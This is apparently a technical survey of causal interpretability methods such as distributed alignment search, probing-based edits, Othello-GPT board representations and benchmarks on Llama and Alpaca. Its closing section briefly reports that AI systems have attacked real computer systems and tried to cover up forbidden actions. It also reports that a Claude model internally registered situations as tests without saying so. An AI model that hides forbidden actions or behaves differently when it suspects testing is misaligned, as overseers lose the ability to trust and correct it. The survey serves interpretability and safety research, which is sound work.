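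The scores in the table are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with new pairs for testing and found the same decline from the early layers to the last. The decline vanished when they allowed non-linear maps, so it may show only that a rotation can no longer separate the two comparisons by the last layer, not that the network has already merged them into its answer.

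The second of the three causal models is a less detailed version of the first, since a network that makes both comparisons separately also makes the first comparison. Its lower score of 0.90 is surprising, because the rotation that scored 1.00 for both comparisons already passes when only the first is swapped and would do about as well for the second model. Gradient descent most likely got stuck on a worse rotation. A low DAS score may therefore reflect a failed search. Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times because the result depends on the random starting point.

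The main rival model, which stores the first object's identity, scored at chance. Geiger and colleagues also tested a subtler version, in which the subspace for the first comparison holds the two objects separately and later layers compare them. They froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace, looking for a half of it that acts as the first object.

If the base is (A, B, C, D) and the source's first object is B, swapping in that object gives (B, B, C, D). The first pair would then match while the second still differs, so the answer would change from True to False. The swaps had the predicted effect in 50% to 51% of cases, which is chance. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network represents equality but not the identities of the objects.

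### A perfect score for something the network may not have computed

The same test gave the opposite result in a language model. The task came from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which introduced a dataset called Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI). Each of its 2,678 examples is a pair of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because all flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

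A short procedure solves every example. It checks whether the first sentence's noun entails the second's and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not". After training on ordinary inference data, BERT answered 94% of the examples without "not" correctly but only 2% of those with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. Further training on negated examples fixed this. When Geiger and colleagues then swapped whole activation vectors, BERT matched the procedure only on subsets of the data.

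For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT until it answered every example correctly. They rotated only the 768-entry vector above the special token that marks the start of the input, which BERT uses to make its final classification. Rotating the vectors of all tokens together would have required about 15 billion adjustable numbers. The table shows the IIA with 256 directions per variable.

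| Intermediate variables | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Word entailment only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one noun | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Replacing the learned directions with the nearest neurons lowered all of these scores to about 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an independent replication, came close to the perfect score for negation and word entailment, with IIAs of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.87 in its three runs.

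Geiger and colleagues concluded that the layer 9 subspace in BERT is a "data structure" holding the two nouns. They had trained a second rotation inside the subspace and found that half of the subspace acted as the identity of one noun, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. On this reading, BERT stores something like "flowers, plants", and later layers work out whether one noun entails the other. The earlier results alone suggested that BERT had already worked this out by layer 9 and stored the answer in the subspace.

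The digit-adding task shows how such a subspace can still score 1.00. Suppose a network stores the first two digits separately at one location and adds them later. Swapping the whole location from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) replaces both digits, so the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as if the location held their sum. The hypothesis S = X + Y therefore passes on every pair of inputs. Only a smaller swap can distinguish the two cases. Replacing just the first digit gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which would be impossible if the location held only the sum.

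A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that the contents of the subspace determine the variable and that, on the inputs tested, they affect the output only through it. The subspace may still hold separate values that the network has yet to combine into the variable. This does not make the causal model wrong, because an abstraction may map several low-level values to one high-level value.

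I would be wary of treating the equality network as a clean contrast, because the test looked for only one kind of ingredient.

Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* describes a hand-built network in which the neurons for each pair hold the numerical differences between its two objects. These neurons pass every swap test for equality, but the differences alone are not enough to recover either object. The trained network might store something similar. If so, it would also fail the decomposition test without reducing each comparison to a yes or no.

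The BERT result also has a weakness. A broad noun such as "plants" will usually be the more general one in any pair, so the source's entailment relation may often match the relation that the noun swap predicts. A subspace that stores only the relation would pass the test on those pairs. The published description of the pairs does not rule this out. Testing pairs in which the two relations differ would show whether the subspace stores more than the relation.

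### Could the rotation produce the result by itself?

A rotation of a large layer has many adjustable numbers, so DAS might find directions that produce the predicted outputs even in a network that never used the variables. To test this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which solved hierarchical equality only at chance. IIA also stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, and rose only when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. *Sanity Checks* reports an IIA of 0.64 for a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, 256 times the size of the input.

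A very large random layer contains so many combinations of the inputs that some directions change the output in the right way by chance. Even so, 0.64 is far below the 1.00 that DAS reached with 16 neurons in the trained network. The more flexible non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tried can exceed 0.80 on a random network.

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* ran this control on BERT, which Geiger and colleagues had not done. With all of BERT's weights randomized, the IIA was between 0.36 and 0.39. In the trained BERT, the IIA was 0.51 when the causal model's predictions were shuffled and 0.50 when its variables were replaced with random labels. DAS therefore could not fit arbitrary hypotheses, although a wrong but plausible causal model would be a harder test.

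*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports two other controls, on a four-billion-parameter model that compares lengths. IIA was close to chance both when each subspace received its values from the source meant for the other variable and when random rotations replaced the learned one. These controls show that the learned directions matter, but they don't test how well a trained rotation would do in a network that lacks the variables.

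In one BERT control, randomising the final classifier and the two layers after the swap left the model unable to do the task, but a rotation trained on this damaged network still had an IIA of 0.70. Layer 9 was intact and still contained the information about the nouns and the negation. DAS found directions along which swapping this information made the random layers produce the predicted answer more often than chance. A network can therefore have an IIA well above chance even if it does not use the information to solve the task.

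## Causal probing: reading out a concept and then changing it

In causal probing, a researcher trains a probe to read a concept off the activations, uses the probe to change that concept, and then checks whether the network behaves differently. Unlike in DAS, the researcher does not use the network's outputs when searching for directions.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, illustrate the procedure with the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". BERT has to fill in the hidden verb, and should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. The test has four steps:

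1. Run BERT on many sentences, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence with the number of its subject (singular or plural).
2. Train a probe to predict the label from the activations.
3. Use the probe to alter the activations for a new sentence, either erasing the subject's number or setting it to plural.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether BERT now prefers "lock".

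This requires only labels, whereas DAS needs pairs of inputs and a causal model's prediction for each pair. A successful edit is also harder to dismiss as a product of the search, since step 2 didn't train the probe to affect the verb. However, the probe may find a direction that correlates with number but that later layers don't use, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

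### The mathematics of erasing and setting

A linear probe reads a yes-or-no concept from an activation vector h as w·h, where w is a direction of length 1. To erase the concept, the researcher projects h onto the probe's null space, which contains every vector with a reading of zero:

h′ = h − (w·h) w

To set the concept to a value v, the researcher moves h along w until the reading is v:

h′ = h + (v − w·h) w

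The two-neuron network for "p and q" illustrates both edits. A probe for p learns w = (0.94, 0.34), the direction the rotation assigned to p. Setting p to 1 on the input (0, 1) therefore has the same effect as the swap in rotated coordinates and changes the answer to True. Erasing p on the input (1, 1) gives activations of −0.34 and 0.94, the same as for the input (0, 1). In this network, erasing p is the same as setting it to false, because a probe reading of zero means "false".

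In a large network, a new probe can often still read the concept after one projection. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore repeats the process. If the matrix W holds a probe's weights and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the projection I − W⁺W sets all of that probe's readings to zero. INLP then trains another probe on what remains, and stops when no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

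*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. The proof shows that a linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if it saw only the mean of each example's class, and equal means make the classes indistinguishable. Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. The smallest edit that achieves this, measured by mean squared change, is

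r(h) = h − S⁺ P S (h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that covary with the labels, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) describes switching a concept in the same terms: the edit reverses the sign of the covariance instead of making it zero.

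If the four inputs of the two-neuron network are equally common, LEACE sets the reading for p to its average of 0.5. No input produces this value, and the network then outputs False for every input.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose one class has activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while the other always has 0. Both classes have mean 0, but a later layer that computes absolute values can still separate them.

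### Concepts that BERT encodes but barely uses

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94%.

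| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
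| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above the guessing rate, yet erasing this information improved BERT's predictions by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure hurt BERT's predictions, although six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

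The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong, because erasing that information did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that it uses grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions to erase them, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

These figures are for words BERT could see in its input. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 respectively for random directions. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word.

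### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can mislead in two ways. If it leaves some of the concept intact, a network that uses the concept may appear not to. If it also disturbs other information, the behaviour may change for an unrelated reason. Canby and colleagues measure these problems separately:

- **Completeness** is how fully the edit changes the target concept.
- **Selectivity** is how well it leaves other concepts alone.

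They train separate "validation" probes to judge the edited activations. Each validation probe gives a probability for every value of a concept, and δ is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, from 0 to 1. When the aim is to set a new value,

completeness = 1 − δ(reading after the edit, intended reading)

selectivity = 1 − δ(reading of another concept after the edit, its reading before) / m

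where m is the largest change possible. If the aim is "plural" and the validation probe gives plural a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the intended reading is an even split, and a similar rescaling keeps the score between 0 and 1. The harmonic mean of the two scores is called reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but it has a reliability close to zero.

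Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT's choice of verb. The goal was to change BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number ("boy") without changing its representation of the number of another noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table gives each method's scores in the final layer, at the strength at which it was most reliable.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
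|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value, linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a value, nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a value, nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases, linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activations to the opposite side of each probe's boundary. For most strengths of this push, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. It was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, and the nonlinear methods did better in the first nine.

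INLP's low completeness matters for amnesic probing, which uses INLP to erase concepts. Phrase boundaries might have survived the erasure in a form that BERT could still use. However, the low score may partly be an artefact of the measurement. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without grammatical number, and their outputs on such activations may mean little. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with erasure and recommend changing a concept's value instead.

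Selectivity also covers only the concepts that the researchers check, and here they checked one. Completeness is measured with a validation probe, so a score of 1.00 means that the edit changed what another probe reads, which may differ from what BERT uses.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, raise a similar concern about the probes that guide the edits, whose boundary between singular and plural may not match the model's own. Their method uses no such probes and instead changes the activations in whatever direction most increases the score of "run" relative to "runs". It was more reliable than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. But it is a weak test of whether the model uses grammatical number, because it would raise the score of "run" whether or not the model represents number.

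### Othello-GPT: recovering a board from lists of moves

A game offers a stricter test than a choice between two verbs, because the rules determine exactly how each edit should change the output. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

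In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of moves, with one token for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received no rules or description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained only on games starting with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

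The team then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, only a little better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, so the probes themselves could not have been working out the board from the moves.

To flip a disc, Li and colleagues kept the nonlinear probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activations x:

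x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α is the step size. They edited the activations for the latest move from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

If Othello-GPT uses the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network computes moves from the board, since it cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games.

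### "Mine or theirs" instead of "black or white"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had performed poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Their accuracy was 75% when discs were labelled black or white, but 99.6% when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello-GPT therefore stores the board in a simpler form than the poor results had suggested.

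*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network alternates between playing black and playing white in Othello. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one procedure for every turn if it labels pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour, which is how people naturally describe the board.

The linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour even if both are easy to read. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that knowing where players had placed discs, without tracking any flips, was enough to explain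 the 75%.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had done almost as well with black and white, at 0.12 errors, because on any single turn, changing a disc's color is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "theirs". A successful edit therefore could not show that black and white were the wrong variables. The labels differ only across turns, where adding the "mine" vector gives a disc the color of whichever player is about to move.

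A human concept can thus draw the right distinctions and still misdescribe how a network stores them. Someone who tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that Othello-GPT has no internal board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and add that it isn't always clear which description is more natural. For example, if a network that computes gravity stored the square of a distance, one could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a direct code for the squared distance in Newton's law.

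The corrected board still does not fully describe what the network computes. In the second half of a game, the right moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. The network may use a shortcut for crowded boards, on which most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board as well.

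Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the 192 directions for the board (three states for each of 64 squares) can be built from one shared set of vectors for squares and another for states. Edits based on these vectors left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules and found that probes trained on one game could be used to edit the board of the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

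The training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier research that found a version trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but reject it after a different opening that leads to the same board.

### Readable states that resist editing

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) kept the network design fixed and changed the rules of Othello. The variants relaxed the rule for placing discs, stopped discs from flipping, or did both. Probes could read the board in every variant, but each simplification made edits less effective. With the normal placement rule but no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can then read the colour from the square being full, and the network does not need a separate colour code that an edit could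 change.

Other networks show the same mismatch between what probes can read and what the network uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count clearly from the final layer's activations for the objects, but those activations had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the objects' activations did influence the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often read which broader category a word belongs to in Qwen3 14B, but the directions the probes found had only weak control over the model's predictions.

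A failed edit may also reflect a poor choice of variables. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network to predict the next view of two moving discs, seen as a single row of pixels. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on those probes failed. The researchers then trained a map from positions to activations and overwrote one layer with its output. The later layers then produced the correct view for the new positions. Brodjian and colleagues think the network stores a partly drawn version of the next view instead of the positions, and that the map works because its output approximates that version.

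## Tests on language models with billions of parameters

In BERT, the special token used for classification was an obvious place for DAS to search. A model that generates text has no such token, and any step of its procedure could happen at any layer and above any token. Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters (weights) that follows written instructions, has 32 layers, so an 80-token prompt gives 2,560 vectors to consider. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so its 4,096-by-4,096 rotation matrix contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The researcher also has to choose how many directions each variable gets, and trying every number at every vector would take about ten million searches.

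Boundless DAS, the version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the number of directions, so it needs only one search per vector. On Alpaca, each search took about an hour and a half on one GPU. Searching all 2,560 vectors for a single causal model would take about 3,840 hours, so the researchers tried only seven layers and the tokens near the end of the prompt.

They also rotated one token's vector at a time. Rotating ten tokens together would need a matrix with over 1.6 billion entries, too large for the GPUs they had. They considered it feasible to rotate one token's vector even in a wider network such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and would need a matrix with 205 million entries.

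### Learning how many directions to swap

The number of directions to swap is a whole number, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Boundless DAS therefore uses a soft mask. After the rotation, coordinate k takes a fraction M(k) of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

M(k) = σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Gradient descent learns the boundaries b₁ and b₂ along with the rotation. The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are.

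Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 400. At a temperature of 50, coordinate 350 takes 73% of its value from the source, and coordinate 450 takes 27%. The researchers lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, coordinate 399 would come entirely from the source and coordinate 401 entirely from the base. For evaluation they rounded every fraction to 0 or 1, so the reported scores come from swapping coordinates completely rather than blending two inputs.

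The search used only 5–10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 directions, in the places where it found a variable. In other places, the number of directions it used shrank to zero.

### How Alpaca checks a price

The prompt contains an instruction to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. The researchers had tried other tasks and several other models, but mostly struggled to find a multi-step problem that a model of this size could solve.

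They compared four causal models, all of which always give the right answer. The table shows the best IIA for each and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 0.50 | 0.86 |
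| Midpoint | The point halfway between the limits | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | The two limits, as one unit | 0.60 | 0.72 |

One pair of inputs shows what the boundary models predict. The base has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, which is too low. The source has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which is too high. The answer to both is "no". If the source's result for the lower-limit check replaces the base's, the base price counts as above the lower limit and is still below the upper one, so the answer should become "yes".

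Both boundary models had an IIA at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes changes the network's answer from wrong to right. The figures are the best of three random starts.

The location of the high scores also fits the hypothesis. IIA was high in layer 10 just after the price, dropped over the next four tokens, and rose again at the final token. Alpaca therefore seems to compare the price with the limits soon after processing it and later copy the results to the final token, where it produces its answer.

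The bracket model's low score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the limits come before the price in the prompt and the researchers searched only from the price onwards (plus one earlier token as a control). A transformer can use information stored at earlier tokens, so Alpaca could keep the limits there and retrieve them when needed. The result is evidence against Alpaca carrying the limits forward as a unit, but Alpaca must represent them somewhere to check a price.

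The researchers also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong. The causal model with both boundaries still reached an IIA of 0.71, which they contrast with Alpaca's accuracy of zero on those inputs. Zero is the wrong baseline because, with only two possible answers, a location with no influence passes whenever Alpaca's answer to the base input is wrong and the causal model predicts a change. The scores across locations are better evidence that Alpaca uses the same procedure when it fails, since they followed a similar pattern to those in the main experiment (a correlation of 0.84).

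### Moving the subspace to new prompts

A subspace that holds the result of a comparison should keep working when irrelevant details change. The researchers learned a subspace for the limits 5.49 and 8.49, where its IIA was 0.94. Without further training, it scored 0.95 for the limits 2.51 and 5.51. The subspaces for both boundaries scored 0.83 when the prompt began with an unrelated sentence, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In the "True" or "False" test, IIA dropped in the top layers of the final token, probably because Alpaca has already started to turn the result into a particular word there.

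These tests guard against chance findings, which are more likely in larger networks. In a seven-billion-parameter network with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 that always giving the most common answer would score. The directions it found made the network more likely to output "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish between the two. The researchers could find directions for "dog" and "give" in the same way. The random network's IIA fell to zero on all of the transfer tests.

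The evidence that Alpaca uses the two comparisons is therefore good. But the causal model treats each comparison as a single step, so it doesn't explain how Alpaca determines that 3.50 is more than 1.30.

### Benchmarks for isolating a variable

Like the edits in causal probing, a swap can disturb information other than its target. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that tests for this as well as for the intended change, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a method has proposed a subspace for a city's continent. Copying that subspace from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". Copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark gives each subspace three scores:

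- **Cause** is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- **Isolate** is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged.
- **Disentangle** is the average of the two.

Swapping everything the network stores about a city would score close to 1 on Cause and 0 on Isolate, and swapping a location with no influence would do the reverse, so both useless swaps would average about 0.5. Huang and colleagues also hold back some entities or prompts for testing. The best method they tried on Llama2-7B was a multi-task version of DAS, which trains a subspace to meet both requirements. Even a perfect method might score below 1, because the network may not store two attributes separately when one determines the other, as a city's country determines its continent.

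*MIB* includes part of this benchmark, along with multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. The next table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B at each method's best layer. One of the methods uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
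|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (simple questions) | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the right answer (school science) | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| The carried one in two-digit addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS did best in every row. The autoencoder's features did worse than plain neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to separate concepts that share neurons.

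The carried one is the "1" carried to the tens column when the units add up to ten or more. 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, every method scored at about chance level. The researchers suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that directions can't capture.

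### Cheaper searches

A full DAS search is slow even in a small language model. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports that such a search of Gemma-2-2B, on the simple multiple-choice questions, took 510 minutes. It covered all 26 layers at the final token, with several subspace sizes.

Their alternative first identifies which layers are worth searching. For each variable, they record how swapping it in the causal model changes the output across many pairs of inputs. They do the same for each layer, swapping its whole vector in the network. A layer is promising if swapping it has the same effects as swapping the variable, such as changing the answer from B to D on one pair and leaving it unchanged on another.

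Optimal transport then matches all the variables to layers at once. Each variable has a fixed amount of "mass" to distribute over the layers, and each unit of mass sent to a layer adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the variable's effects and the layer's. The distribution with the lowest total penalty puts most of a variable's mass on the layers whose effects are most like its own, and irrelevant layers can receive almost none.

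Running DAS only in the chosen layers cut the time to 25 minutes, while average IIA fell from 0.896 to 0.875. Nearly all of the drop was in IIA for the position of the right answer, which fell from 0.922 to 0.881. This may be because swapping a whole vector also moves everything else stored in it, which can obscure the effect of one variable.

The saving looks smaller next to other cheap methods. Selecting from the directions along which activations vary most took 15 minutes and reached 0.857.

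### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points around a circle, which suggests that it would move six steps around the circle instead.

They first used DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer in the vector above the final token. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months to add had the predicted effect over 95% of the time. Just after those neurons, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and IIA for the answer reached 100% after the layer. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the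 two inputs, but this result fits either procedure.

Swaps between different tasks can distinguish a network that computes the ordinary sum from one that moves around a circle of 12. When Feucht and colleagues copied the subspace for the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". They also copied from questions about months into addition problems. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a network that moved around a circle of 12 would store the same result for both, but Llama gave different numbers for the two. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of these swaps, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

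The same experiment helps explain some of Llama's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its result into an addition problem can produce the correct sum, 30. For the month questions Llama got wrong, 63% of swaps gave the correct sum, so many of the errors seem to arise when Llama converts the sum to a month.

The addition differs from the method taught in school. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to read where a sum falls in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. In a cycle of 10, for example, 14 and 24 share a position. Changing the features these probes read also changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to amplify the features tenfold, so the features may not determine the answer by themselves. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that perform the addition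 in all four tasks.

This may explain why MIB found so little sign of a carried one in the same model. A network that tracks the whole sum's position in several cycles can produce each digit without computing a carry.

### Grammar across languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used DAS to test whether a model handles a grammatical rule the same way in different languages. They studied fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

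Using English sentences, researchers learned a single direction in a model's activations that affects verb choice. When the model processes "The man near the cabinet", replacing the value along this direction with the value from "The men near the cabinet" makes the model prefer "are" to "is". Swapping values along the same direction also affected verb choice in other languages, such as Italian and Bulgarian, far more than in a control that paired the same sentence openings with unrelated words. The researchers found similar transfer for the gender of pronouns and for clauses such as "I know what she saw".

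The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Perhaps the directions for different languages partly overlap, since neither one fully shared variable nor a separate one for each language fits this pattern. Boguraev and colleagues report changes in the odds of each word instead of IIA, so their results can't be compared directly with the scores above.

### The gap to frontier models, and a change of priorities at Anthropic

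Most of the models in these experiments have between one and eight billion parameters. Studies of how models bind entities to attributes cover a range of model sizes. The largest model tested, in a study of how it tracks characters' beliefs, has 405 billion parameters. Some current models have trillions, though Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their strongest models. Outside researchers can't run these tests on models whose weights are private.

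The experiments above differ from frontier models more in their tasks than in model size. They use short prompts with a fixed format and usually score a single word or number, whereas frontier models write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps. Researchers would need a causal model of that behaviour before they could search for its variables in the network.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how its models work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the need for partial answers has become more urgent.

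One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

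Lindsey considers translating activations into text more tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The method needs no causal model in advance, so it can find things researchers did not think to look for. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

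Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The strong scores for selected neurons in MIB lend the hypothesis some support, although DAS still did better. If Cammarata is right, researchers could often swap neurons directly without searching for a rotation, but they would still need the swaps to check what the network uses each neuron for.

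## How language models bind entities to their attributes

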